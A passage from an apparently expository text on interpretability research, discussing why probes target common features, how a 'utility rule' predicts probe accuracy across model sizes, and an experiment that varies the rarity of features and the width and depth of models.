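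Researchers also tend to probe for common features because they need labelled examples, and a few thousand French passages, for instance, are easy to find. Huang and colleagues could look for the order of their hundred tokens only because they had invented the task, and nobody has a list of the rare tasks that a model learns from ordinary text. A single fact, such as the year a particular bridge opened, has only one answer to label, so prompting the model for it is more practical than training a probe.

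The utility rule suggests that a probe's score for a single feature should be near chance in models too small to keep the feature, jump at some size, and then change little. The binding experiments in Pythia showed this pattern, but the rule doesn't explain why accuracy stopped at about 0.7. Nobody has measured how often tracking the kind of pairs used in those experiments helps a model predict ordinary text.

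A more direct test would probe models of several sizes for features that range from very common to very rare in the training data but are otherwise similar. If extra capacity goes into rarer features, the common ones should look the same at every size, and probes should detect rarer features in wider models. Repeating the test with models that differ only in depth would show whether added layers have the same effect.
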